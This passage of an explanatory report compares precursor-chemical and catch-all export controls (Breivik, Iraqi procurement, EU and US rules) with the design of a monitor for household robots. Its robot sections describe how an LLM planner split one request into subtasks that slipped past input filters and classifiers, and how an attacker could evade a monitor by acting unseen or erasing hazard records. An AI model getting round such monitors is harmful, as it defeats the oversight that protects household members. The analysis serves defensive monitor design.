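This combination would have looked less suspicious if many of the other 40 people also owned guns, ran a firm and bought fertiliser. PST might also have had to investigate a few innocent farmers.

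Breivik's farm gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser. He had a firm called Breivik Geofarm, and in the spring he moved to a farm at Åsta, where he made the explosives. PST argues that it couldn't reasonably have registered everybody who bought a product as common as fertiliser. The same reason might satisfy a seller today, because the European Union's definition of a professional user includes part-time farmers and doesn't depend on how much land they have. The warning sign about uncommon quantities would help only if the seller asked what he was growing and how much fertiliser the crop needed.

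PST's rules for keeping data would also have interfered. The service may hold unverified information about a person for up to four months while deciding whether it is relevant. If an officer had entered Breivik's name on 3 December, PST would have had to delete it in early April unless new information had emerged. A search for his name when he bought the fertiliser in May would have found nothing. Sellers must now keep records of restricted chemicals for 18 months, which would have covered that gap.

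PST, which already visited companies that export sensitive goods, thinks it might have done better by also asking fertiliser sellers to report customers who seemed odd. PST considers it "not unlikely" that Breivik's purchase would then have led to a report and perhaps a visit to the farm, where officers would have had much more to see than in December. But PST didn't examine the circumstances of the purchase, so it couldn't judge whether the seller had any reason to be suspicious.

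A confidential US customs report suggested that stronger coordination between Norwegian police and customs could have prevented the attacks, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011). The 22 July Commission was more cautious, finding that better routines and a "broader focus" could have alerted PST to Breivik, but that it had no basis for saying that the service could or should have stopped him (NewsInEnglish.no (2012)). A later Norwegian government review quotes the commission's call for PST to show more drive, creativity and willingness to identify new threats.

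After the attacks, PST did the checks it had skipped. It decided to contact 139 people, most of whom it found through records of companies that Breivik had dealt with, and 29 of them were on the December list. It had concerns about 12 of the 139. It paid particular attention to two people, both on the December list, whom it suspected of buying chemicals for explosives, and police arrested one of them.

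The list was therefore more useful than it had looked. If PST's suspicions were right, at least three of the 41 people, including Breivik, deserved an investigation. Investigating everyone on the list would have given a precision of about 7%, with some 38 people investigated needlessly. The same search would have returned 62 names in late April and 76 on the day of the attacks, and PST notes that other companies were selling similar goods to Norway.

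### Results of the reporting rules

In 2015, a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police prevent a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The buyer had reportedly used a false identity, so checking his name alone might have revealed little. The European Commission's 2018 evaluation mentions several cases in which reports helped stop terrorists, but describes only this one.

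It is much harder to say how often this happens. The evaluation notes that accurate statistics are "rarely available", including on the number of suspicious transactions. One country with five million people had recorded close to 150 reports since the 2013 regulation came into force. This total includes thefts and disappearances, and most of the reports came from national authorities and the police, so it is a poor measure of how well shops detect suspicious customers. Precision and recall cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the reports were justified and how many bomb makers nobody reported.

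The cost estimates are also doubtful. The evaluation estimates that reporting costs businesses between €96 million and €368 million a year, with a best estimate of €232 million. The EU had about 100 times as many people as the country with 150 reports. If reporting was equally common everywhere, there would have been about 15,000 reports across the EU over the whole period, or a few thousand a year. Each would have cost more than €50,000, which is probably too high. The evaluation also had little evidence from businesses, because only 24 of the 273 invited to its online survey replied.

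Restricting sales seems to have made the chemicals harder to get. Twelve national authorities, 70% of those that submitted assessments, reported a clear fall in availability to the public. In one country that had faced many attempts to misuse them, the annual number of police cases involving precursors fell by a third. Yet attacks with homemade explosives killed at least 195 people in Europe between November 2015 and May 2017. We can't tell from these figures whether the regulation worked, because the number of people attempting attacks was also changing.

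The evaluation is clearer that one method, registering sales, failed. The 2013 regulation allowed countries to let the public buy some restricted chemicals if the seller registered the transaction. After attacks, investigators often found that the terrorists had registered under their real names. Someone planning to die in an attack has little reason to fear a record that the police will read afterwards. Registration could have helped prevent attacks only if somebody had read the entries in time, but in most countries that used it, no authority checked them systematically.

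The 2019 regulation dropped this option. It also defined professional users and introduced the checks on business customers, after terrorists had obtained restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professionals. The European Commission adopted a programme in June 2020 to collect data on how the new rules perform, and held a public consultation on them from March to June 2025. Its evaluation was still under way that November.

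## How catch-all export rules control unlisted goods by their end use

Drug and explosives rules mostly list the chemicals that sellers have to watch. A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted goods because of their suspected end use, meaning what the buyer will do with them. It applies to dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses and include many ordinary pumps, bearings and machine tools. Governments came to rely on these controls after people running weapons programmes learned to buy unlisted goods that met their needs.

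### Iraq's purchases before 1991

In the late 1980s Iraq was secretly trying to build gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Its factories couldn't make the components accurately enough, so it set out to buy enough of them in Europe for 50 centrifuges. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) describes how Iraqi buyers gave drawings of individual components to four companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, so that no single order covered a whole centrifuge. Iraq had already ordered machine tools from some of these companies, and the buyers asked for the components as samples to check a tool's output.

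Iraqi engineers used cover stories to get training too. In 1989, 22 members of the centrifuge programme took a course at Interatom, a German firm that knew about the vacuum inside a centrifuge. They asked to learn about a very different range of pressures. When Interatom's staff said they could teach only the range they worked with, the Iraqis pretended to be disappointed and accepted that training, which they had wanted from the start.

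In 1981 Iraq chose an old electromagnetic method of enriching uranium, partly because the main equipment and software weren't on suppliers' nuclear control lists, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*.

In 1990 Iraq nearly obtained four industrial furnaces, which it said were for making artificial limbs for war victims. Together they would have formed a production line far beyond that need, and one that US officials thought would be excellent for making parts of atomic bombs and missiles. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* recounts that the White House stopped the shipment after the supplier had crated the furnaces. It had to step in because the export control group of the United States and its allies had dropped controls on thirty categories of equipment on 1 July. An official looking at one furnace might have believed the story about artificial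 limbs, but it was much harder to believe for all four.

Better lists would not have solved the whole problem. The US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990, most of them dual-use goods, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. Officials approved these exports after receiving applications that gave a buyer and a claimed end use.

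### The first catch-all rules

The United States introduced a catch-all for nuclear end uses in the early 1980s. Nilsson's *"Catch All" Controls* (2000), a speech by a US Commerce Department official, explains why the government later expanded these controls. As the Cold War ended, it removed many goods from its lists, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. Meanwhile, it discovered that Iraq was using low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

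The government responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, a broader catch-all covering weapons of mass destruction. When the president announced it on 13 December 1990, he also revealed that he had approved several exports of powerful computers. One was going to a Brazilian aircraft company that had helped Iraq develop long-range missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq*. A catch-all can bring a sale like this to officials' attention, but they still have to judge it well.

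The initiative controlled exports by their end use and end user instead of by what the equipment could do. Nilsson reported that more than 95% of US exports fell outside the main control list, so the catch-all could in principle apply to almost anything the country sold abroad. Officials couldn't review all of that trade, so exporters took on much of the work of noticing dangerous sales.

International rules changed more slowly. In a study of nuclear trade controls, Stewart argues that the Iraqi case led to real improvements, but that these were too limited to address the wider risks of nuclear-related trade. Governments prioritized extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, so they preferred voluntary and ad hoc measures to universal ones.

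### Article 4 of the EU regulation

The EU's current rules are in Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) contains in full. Exporters need a licence, formally an "authorisation", for any of the more than 1,800 dual-use items in its Annex I. Article 4 adds unlisted dual-use goods that are or may be intended, entirely or in part, for any of these uses:

- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them;
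- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, such as building the goods into military equipment or using them to produce or test it;
- use as parts for military items that someone exported from an EU country without permission.

The article addresses combinations through the end use of each component. A single harmless component needs a licence if it is going into a weapon, even if the exporter doesn't know what the other components are. But this duty applies only if someone knows or suspects the dangerous end use, which a careful buyer tries to prevent.

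| What the exporter has been told, knows or suspects | What follows | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has informed the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for one of the uses | The exporter needs a licence | All EU countries |
| The exporter is aware that the goods are intended for one of the uses | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence | All EU countries |
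| The exporter has grounds for suspecting that the goods are or may be intended for one of the uses | The exporter needs a licence | 16 countries, including part of Belgium |

An exporter who thinks a pump "may be intended" for a missile factory has grounds for suspicion but isn't aware that it is. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists Italy, Sweden and Czechia among the countries where suspicion is enough to require a licence. Germany, France, the Netherlands and eight others haven't adopted that option. There, an exporter with only a suspicion needs a licence under Article 4 if the authority informs it of the risk.

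When an EU country requires a licence for unlisted goods, it must immediately tell its customs service. It must also give other EU countries and the European Commission the relevant details, especially about the goods and the end user, unless it considers them too sensitive to share. Sharing these details makes it harder for a buyer to take the same order to a company in another EU country.

### Knowledge and red flags in US law

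The US catch-all rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows that unlisted goods will contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and similar rules cover certain military uses. Nilsson explained that an exporter must also apply if it has reason to believe in such a use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

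Without this broad definition, exporters would be safer if they asked fewer questions, just as a robot maker might be if it never looked at its robots' logs. The US government publishes examples of "red flags", signs that a buyer or a stated end use may not be genuine. Nilsson's example is a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. An exporter who notices a red flag must investigate it, and can't simply go ahead if it remains unexplained. The safe choices are to drop the sale or take it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues licences.

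When the rules came in, exporters complained that they didn't know which buyers worried the government. Officials responded with the "is informed" process, in which several agencies review a buyer or a proposed export and warn exporters of an unacceptable risk. They can write to one company, or they can publish the buyer's name in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of regulations, after which all exporters count as informed.

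Publishing a buyer's name warns many exporters at once, but it also alerts the buyer, who may start using another name. It can also reveal what intelligence agencies know. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* reported that the need to protect intelligence might delay publication of the initiative's first lists. A private letter reduces these problems but doesn't warn other exporters.

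A knowledge rule also depends on sellers being willing to act on what they know. In 1987 Iraq asked two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, for a foundry, saying it was for tungsten when it was planned for uranium. Khidir Hamza, then head of the Iraqi programme for making the weapon itself, later recalled that the companies' representatives said openly that they knew the purpose wasn't peaceful. By his account, quoted by Albright, they helped think of cover stories. Iraq eventually turned down their bid of about $120 million. Under a catch-all, sellers who knew this would break the law if they went ahead without telling the authorities, but the authorities would still need another way to find out.

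### An order for loom bearings

In an invented case, a Czech company makes bearings for industrial looms. The bearings aren't precise enough to be on the EU list. A foreign trading company that normally imports dairy products orders 2,000 of them and turns down the usual help with installation.

The export manager finds no match on the control list, but a dairy importer buying loom bearings is a red flag. She asks who will use the bearings and in what machines, and the buyer names a textile mill. If the mill confirms that it is refitting 50 looms with 40 bearings each, the order makes sense, and she can record the answer and ship the goods.

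Suppose instead that the mill has only six looms, which would need 240 bearings. The buyer calls the other 1,760 spares and wants everything sent to a different address. This is a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the bearings are for a weapon. The buyer might be planning to resell them or avoid import duty. Article 4 becomes relevant when the manager discovers that the address belongs to a supplier of the country's ballistic missile programme.

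Czechia has adopted the suspicion trigger, so the Czech exporter now needs a licence if the missiles are of the kind Article 4 covers. An American exporter would probably have reason to believe the bearings were for a missile and would also have to apply. A German exporter would have to decide whether its suspicion amounted to awareness. It could also ask the authority, which might then tell it that it needs a licence.

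Asking the buyer more questions can backfire. At Interatom, an official who had become suspicious told one of the Iraqi leaders that the leader's colleagues were asking about sensitive matters. The leader warned them to be more careful.

Licensing officials can often find out more without alerting the buyer. In the process Nilsson described, the Commerce Department sends applications to other departments, most often Defense, Energy and State, and the intelligence agencies frequently take part. The reviewers consider whether the goods suit the stated use, how much they could contribute to a weapon, and whether there are assurances about how they will be used. They also look at the records of the exporter and end user, the risk of diversion, and the importing country's record on nonproliferation.

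If Czech officials applied these factors to the bearings, they would probably refuse the licence. The quantity doesn't match the mill's needs, and the delivery address makes diversion likely. The manager could still offer to send 240 bearings directly to the mill, though officials might ask why the mill had let its name be used for the larger order.

A more careful buyer could have ordered 240 bearings from each of eight exporters. Each order would have matched the mill's needs, but the total would have been 1,920. As with split orders for drug precursors, only someone who added up the orders would notice the excess. Article 4 doesn't require exporters to report sales they have no reason to suspect.

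### Licences and denials in 2024

EU countries reported 133,470 authorisations and notifications for dual-use trade in 2024, along with 487 denials, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That is about 274 for each denial. But 112,794 of the authorisations and notifications came under general authorisations, which let any exporter who meets the conditions send certain goods to certain countries without a separate decision on each sale. Without these, there were 20,676 licences, or about 42 for each denial.

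Catch-all decisions make up a very small share of EU dual-use export authorisations. In the breakdown by type and country in the staff working document accompanying the European Commission's report, the entries for unlisted goods add up to 161, worth about €263 million, or 0.12% of all authorisations and notifications. Some of the 161 may not rest on Article 4, because the reporting definitions in Respectus's *EU – Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* also count three other articles as catch-all controls, including one on surveillance technology. The main report gives a much larger figure of €3.2 billion for "other/non-listed items", but most of that comes from separate national control measures in France and Spain.

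The number of catch-all denials is unknown because the working document gives only a total for denials, without the legal basis for each. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) attributes all 487 denials to security risks related to end use, but officials also consider the end use of listed goods, so this doesn't identify the catch-all cases.

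A small number of denials may mean that the system works well, since exporters may drop suspicious orders before applying and weapons buyers may avoid companies that ask questions. It is equally consistent with a system that misses most of the dangerous trade, because smugglers don't apply for licences and a good cover story can win approval. The $1.5 billion of licences for Iraq would have looked like a low denial rate at the time. Licensing statistics, like the reports on explosives precursors, can't be used to calculate recall.

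Enforcement figures have a similar weakness. Reported infringements rose 41%, from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 122 to 144. This could mean that more companies broke the rules or that authorities caught more of them. Staff numbers were stable, so extra staff are unlikely to explain the rise. The figures also cover dual-use rules in general, and most of the cases may not have involved unlisted goods.

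### Uncertainty, lost sales and uneven use

Exporters have objected to catch-all controls from the start because a list is easier to follow than a duty to notice a suspicious end use. Some Commerce Department officials and industry groups reportedly opposed the 1990 initiative, arguing that it would block billions of dollars in US sales. A decade later, Nilsson acknowledged that catch-all controls had sometimes burdened both government and industry, but he thought they were worth it.

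The "is informed" process and the published red flags were partly an answer to this. A licence requirement also isn't a ban, and EU countries granted 161 authorisations for unlisted goods in 2024. Some were for small sums, with Denmark's nine licences averaging about €5,400. Still, a small company may find it cheaper to turn down an odd-looking order than to investigate it or wait for a decision. Nobody knows how much lawful trade is lost this way, because orders that companies turn down don't appear in the licensing figures.

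EU countries use the rules unevenly. Czechia issued 48 of the 161 authorisations and Latvia 22. Germany issued none, although it issued 5,924 ordinary individual licences, the most of any EU country. The 16 countries that now have the suspicion trigger issued 112 of the authorisations, and the other 11 issued 49. The trigger can't explain all of the difference, since Czechia and Latvia alone issued 70 of the 112, while Austria, Romania and Slovenia have the trigger and issued none.

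Every EU country has the "informed" and "aware" triggers, and governments must consider the information they receive from each other, but critics can reasonably worry that buyers will still look for the country with the most lenient rules. Germany's figure of zero doesn't prove inaction, because its authority may have refused applications or persuaded exporters to drop them. In June 2026 the European Commission launched an evaluation of the whole regulation to identify shortcomings like these.

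### Rerouting through other countries

Buyers can also hide the end user behind a company in another country. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, said in a 1999 interview that the programme had relied mainly on front companies abroad, including in Japan and Singapore. Albright quotes him as saying that these companies bought the equipment and passed it on for commissions of 15 to 25%. On a machine costing $1 million, that adds $150,000 to $250,000, which a government determined to have a nuclear weapon can easily afford.

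When one country tightens its rules, buyers tend to look for suppliers or transshipment companies elsewhere. Nilsson therefore argued that all responsible countries should adopt catch-all controls. A coalition of 39 members, including the EU countries, the United States and Japan, has taken a similar approach to Russia, with members applying largely the same export restrictions. This leaves fewer places to buy from directly, but goods can still pass through countries outside the coalition.

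Buyers of computing power don't even need to move the goods. They can rent access to advanced AI chips in a data centre abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls intended to stop people from using third-country data centres to get round restrictions on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.)

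The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying US-based companies. The rule combines an end-use control with a cruder destination control, which customs officers can apply without knowing who will rent the chips.

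### Turning Russian purchases into a list

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments used evidence about end use to write new lists. Investigators could identify foreign components in captured or destroyed weapons. The European Commission reports that in 2024 the EU used information from the battlefield to expand its restrictions on "advanced technology items". The EU and its partners also publish a common list, by customs code, of high-priority goods that Russia seeks for its weapons, such as electronic components.

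Article 4 already covers many such goods if the exporter knows that they are for military use in Russia, which is under an EU arms embargo. But a customs officer can't tell by looking at a chip whether it will go into a washing machine or a missile. A customs code is much easier to check, and a company can program its ordering system to hold every shipment with a given code for review. Because companies can't identify the final buyer from a list alone, the G7 countries and the European Commission issued guidance in September 2024 to help them recognize Russian methods of evasion.

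The disadvantage is that investigators can add a component to a list this way only after it has reached Russia, gone into a weapon and turned up on the battlefield. Albright noted in 2001 that Western governments had closed specific loopholes only after a major scandal. Once a component is listed, buyers can switch to a substitute, as illicit drug makers do when a precursor comes under control. A catch-all can cover the substitute before it is listed, if someone recognizes what it is for.

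### The suspended US rule on affiliates

Lists of buyers have a similar weakness, because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to any firm in which they own at least 50%. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so the rule would cover a firm owned 30% by one and 25% by another. Exporters would have to trace who owns their customers, which can be difficult when ownership records are secret or out of date.

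The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. During the suspension, a subsidiary doesn't automatically face the same restrictions as its listed owner, but an exporter who knows about the owner still has a reason to ask where the goods are going.

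## What a robot monitor would need to record and connect

Controls on drug precursors, explosives precursors and exports all depend on people who keep and compare records. A robot monitor could use most of the same methods. The table pairs each legal measure with something a household robot or its maker might do.

| Legal device | What it does | Possible robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| List | Names the goods that need control | A list of objects the robot always tracks, such as bleach, medicines and gas taps |
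| Quantity limit | Caps what one buyer gets in a period | A cap on a running total, such as tablets taken from a packet in a day |
| Combination warning | Draws attention to odd purchases | A check for states that are dangerous together, such as bleach in a cup that is about to hold coffee |
| Customer record | Shows who bought what, and when | A record of who gave each command and what the robot then did |
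| Duty to report | Makes a seller pass on suspicions quickly | An alert to the household or the maker |
| Knowledge trigger | Requires a licence if the exporter knows or suspects a dangerous end use | A pause when the robot's record points to a harmful use |
| Official notice | Warns exporters about a buyer or a shipment | An update from the maker about a newly discovered combination |
| Exchange between suppliers | Lets one supplier's records explain another's | Shared records between robots or makers |

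Official notices might work better for robots than for exporters, because a maker can send the same update to every connected robot overnight.

Counting robot commands is a poor way to detect harmful plans. A methamphetamine maker needs kilograms of pseudoephedrine, so the purchases add up to a total that can be checked against a limit. Commands are free and never run out, and no number of requests to move a cup would be suspicious in itself. A monitor can still count what the commands use up, such as tablets, but some harms need so little material that no sensible limit would catch them. For example, half a cup of bleach can cause harm, but it is a normal amount for a cleaning robot to pour.

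Counting is also harder for a robot than for a shop's till. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 15 tasks, some of which require a robot to count its own repeated actions. At key moments, similar-looking scenes require different actions depending on what happened earlier. Existing control software had substantial trouble with these tasks, and adding memory improved the results.

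A robot that serves coffee has a large advantage over a shop that sells chemicals, because the robot is present at the end use. A shop can't see how a chemical is used after the sale, which is why the law requires sellers to ask so many questions about end use in advance. The robot can look into the cup, ask who the coffee is for or refuse to pour, and nobody is harmed before it pours. But if a person takes over the last step, for example by pouring the coffee after the robot has soaked the cup, the robot has no more control over the outcome than a shop has after a sale.

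### Commands and completed actions

A useful record has four parts: who gave the command, the plan, the actions the robot completed, and the resulting state of each object.

A command doesn't always come from the account holder. Housemates may share an account, and a command can also come from another program, such as a calendar that orders coffee at seven every morning. The record should therefore include the account, the speaker if the robot can recognise them, and how the command arrived.

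The monitor's log should also include refused commands. Suppose someone asks for bleach in their brother's coffee, gets a refusal, and then asks the robot to soak a cup. The refused command is the best clue to the purpose of the second, but a log of completed actions would omit it. For AI agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers log how an agent broke down its goal and which plans it rejected, along with its inputs, actions and outcomes.

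A plan is only a forecast of what the robot will do. If the plan included washing the cup but the gripper dropped the sponge, the bleach is still in the cup. The record should mark the cup as clean only after the robot has confirmed that it was washed.

### When the planner does the splitting

The monitor should record the plan because a single command can produce a harmful combination of subtasks. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this with office software in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper for a 2026 symposium. In their set-up, a language model plans each request by dividing it into three subtasks for other programs to carry out.

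One request asked for customer account data to sync to an online dashboard so that board members could see live figures on their personal devices. The planner itself split this single message into three routine steps: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with an external connection. Together, these steps would send personal data outside the company without the approval its policy requires.

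Ahad and colleagues had a language model write 14 such requests in ordinary business language, and 10 of them led to plans that counted as violations. An input filter flagged none of the requests, and the two classifiers that could block a subtask flagged none of the 42 subtasks. Another classifier, which could not block anything, flagged 16 of the 42, but it also flagged 7 of 24 subtasks from harmless requests, so its warnings were of little use.

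The paper reports that checking whole plans caught all ten violations, but a plan counted as a violation only if the main plan-checker had judged it unsafe, so that checker couldn't have missed any. A better test is the second check, a set of fixed rules that trace sensitive data from where a plan collects it to where it ends up. These rules caught nine of the ten violations and flagged none of the eight harmless plans. With so few plans, though, a check that wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless plans would still pass all eight about one time in ten.

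The programs were also simulated, and the harm was a breach of company policy, so the 71% success rate is weak evidence about robots, but the mechanism carries over. Suppose someone asks a robot to save space under the sink by emptying all the half-used cleaning bottles into one. The planner turns this into a series of pours, and the bottle ends up holding both bleach and an acidic descaler, which react and release toxic chlorine gas. The command log shows one sensible-sounding request, and each pour looks like any other. A monitor that receives the complete plan before the first pour can compare the ingredients while they are still in separate bottles.

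### A mark that stays on the cup

When the steps belong to different plans, the monitor has to rely on the state of the objects. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsMem, a memory system for household robots that suits this purpose. It stores each change as a fact with five parts: the object, the attribute that changed, the new value, how the robot found out, and the time. ObsMem would record the bleach in the earlier example as "cup 3; contents; bleach; seen by the robot; Monday 19:02".

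The mark then stays until the contents of that cup change. In the table, the robot carries out twenty unrelated actions between the bleach and the coffee.

| Step | Event | Contents of cup 3 | Location of cup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot pours in bleach | Bleach | Sink |
| 2–11 | It folds towels, closes a window and does eight other chores | Bleach | Sink |
| 12 | It moves the cup | Bleach | Table |
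| 13–22 | It does ten more chores | Bleach | Table |
| 23 | Someone asks for coffee in cup 3 | Bleach, so the monitor stops the robot | Table |

A monitor that checked only the last twenty actions before the coffee command would cover steps 3 to 22, which include the move but not the bleach. The object record needs one line, no matter how many chores come in between.

The mark also has to follow the bleach. If the robot pours the bleach from the cup into a jug, the jug needs a mark too. The cup keeps its mark until it is washed, because some residue remains.

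A monitor also needs to record whether the robot saw something itself or was told about it, because an attacker can lie to the robot. ObsMem makes this distinction and labels each belief as fresh, stale, uncertain or contradicted. If a housemate claims to have washed a cup, for example, ObsMem stores the claim as a report, not an observation.

ObsMem treats the most recent fact about an object as current, so if the robot later mistakes the bleach in the cup for water, the error could replace the correct entry. For safety work, ObsMem would need to require stronger evidence to remove a hazard mark than to add one. Some clean cups will then be wrongly marked as hazardous, but the robot can resolve this by washing them.

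### How the chain breaks

The record can be wrong from the first step. If the robot mistakes the bleach bottle for vinegar, every later entry will repeat the error, making the record useless even though it is consistent. The robot can also attach a correct label to the wrong cup, since many households own several identical cups.

Someone may rinse the cup, swap it for another or put it back in the cupboard while the robot isn't looking. After a few hours, the robot can't be sure about much of the kitchen. It is better for the robot to inspect the cup just before filling it, when the cup's state matters, than to raise an alarm over every object it is unsure about.

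The robot's record has no entry for steps a person does by hand. An attacker who understands the record can pour the bleach while the robot is charging and then give it only the benign command to serve coffee. Inspection may still help if the robot can tell bleach from water.

Finally, a robot can lose its record when it is restarted, factory reset or replaced, or when new entries overwrite old ones. Afterwards, it should treat the contents of every cup as unknown instead of assuming that they are all clean. The reset should also be recorded somewhere that the reset doesn't erase.

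AI models often lose track of objects that have moved or changed state. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave models long histories of activity in simulated homes, followed by a task that depended on something in the history. In 1,052 of the tasks, an object had moved or changed state amid unrelated activity, and the model had to act on the latest state. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the models that received the whole history as text, succeeded in 53.9% of these tasks. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 25.8% on its own and 72.0% with a memory system called TeleMem.

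Newer models would probably score higher, but the kind of mistake is still instructive. Liang and colleagues examined 400 of GPT-5.4-mini's failures across all their task types and found that 61.3% began with the model acting on a belief that its own history contradicted. When they added as many past camera images as would fit, the model's average success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, even though it was processing about five times as much input.

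Zhang and colleagues' results also support this. For 88% of their questions about a household's past, ObsMem's top five search results included at least one record from a relevant session, but on average those five results contained only 54% of the events needed for the answer. A monitor with this weakness might find a record from Monday evening but miss the one involving the bleach.

These tests are harder than a monitor's job in one way, because the models had to work out what mattered after the fact. A monitor that always tracks bleach can update the cup's entry at the moment of pouring, so it never has to search for that event later. The tests are easier in another way, because ObsMem received correct labels for every object and for what the robot could see, while a real robot has to infer both from its cameras.

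Correcting a mistake is a separate problem. If the robot discovers that the bottle held vinegar after all, it must also correct the jug's mark and any plan that avoided the jug. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, found no robot benchmark that tests whether a correction carries through to later plans.

### Which records to join

All of this assumes that the commands involving the bleach and the coffee appear in the same record. The monitor's designer has to decide how widely to link commands.

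| Records joined by | A split that the monitor could catch | A split that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two dangerous steps in one plan | Bleach and coffee as separate tasks |
| User | One person's commands over several days | Commands from several accounts |
| Robot | Everybody's commands to one robot | A second robot that serves the coffee |
| Household | All the robots and accounts in one home | Steps carried out in different homes |
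| Maker | All of one maker's robots | Robots from another maker |

For hazards like the bleached cup, it makes sense to join records by household, since cups rarely leave home. Joining records across a maker's customers would help detect rarer plans, such as several robots in different homes each preparing one ingredient, but it would also link the records of many strangers who happen to own the same product. The Norwegian list of one company's 41 customers did something similar on a small scale.

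Robots can often share the information they need without sharing who gave the commands. For example, if the cleaning robot passes on the mark for cup 3, the serving robot can refuse to fill it. The same approach works for rooms. If one robot takes the battery out of a smoke alarm and another leaves a pan on a lit hob, a shared entry reading "kitchen; smoke alarm; off" connects the two actions. The approach works less well when a person's purpose, rather than a dangerous object, connects the commands, as when someone uses several robots to learn a neighbour's daily routine.

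Deciding who may combine the records is harder. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents, responsible for keeping records coherent across agents and organisations. A home with a vacuum robot from one company and a kitchen robot from another may have no such operator. The two makers could agree on a format for hazard marks, or the household could run its own hub. But the person who manages the hub may be the attacker, so at least the hazard marks should be difficult for any single user to delete without leaving a trace. The Singapore Consensus likewise recommends logs that reveal tampering.

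### How long to keep them

Sellers of restricted explosives precursors keep customer details for a fixed 18 months, and they usually don't learn when the customer has used up the chemical. A robot can often detect when a hazard is over, so it can delete the bleach entry once it has washed the cup, whether that happens an hour or a week later.

This rule needs two exceptions. Somebody may break the cup and throw it away without the robot seeing, so old marks should expire after the robot has looked for the object and failed to find it. And if the monitor stopped an apparent attack, washing the cup shouldn't erase the record of it. The monitor could keep a short note of the alarm for some months, in case the same person tries again with a different cup.

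Recorders in other machines keep much less. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Investigators use these devices to explain crashes, which usually have causes shortly beforehand. Monday evening's bleach and Thursday morning's coffee are about 60 hours apart, so even the longest of these recordings would no longer include the bleach.

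### The ethical black box

The robot researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in 2017 that robots should carry a similar recorder, an "ethical black box", to help investigators find out why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that it was still unclear what the box should record, how often and over what period, and how it could protect privacy.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for recording some of this data. The box can store text commands, the robot's replies, motor positions, sensor readings, camera images and sound clips. It can also store each decision with a reason, such as "obstacle detected". It might record motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and images every ten. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

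The draft covers two of the four kinds of information a monitor needs fairly well: commands and completed actions. It has no dedicated field for the state of objects or for the person who gave a command, although manufacturers may add their own fields. Nearly all the operational fields are optional, so a robot could meet the standard by recording little more than the time and a checksum, a number used to detect whether an entry has been damaged.

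The box is also designed to receive data from the robot and send nothing back, so that it can't disturb what it records. A monitor has to be able to stop the robot, so it is a different kind of device, but both could receive the same stream of data.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident with a wearable robot. Volunteer investigators considered the black box's data alongside interviews with the wearer and witnesses. A monitor usually has to decide without interviews, but a robot can at least ask a simple question, such as whether anyone has washed a particular cup.

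### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require two kinds of logs from 20 January 2027. A machine's control system must log the version of its safety software and data about interventions in the machine, and keep this log for five years after each upload of the software. Machines that can change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy must also record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and keep these data for one year.

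The first duty mainly covers who changed the machine. The second could cover a monitor, if the monitor counts as a safety system, and the record would then include why it allowed the coffee. The record would include the bleach entry only if the monitor had used it, so neither duty requires a full record of commands and cups.

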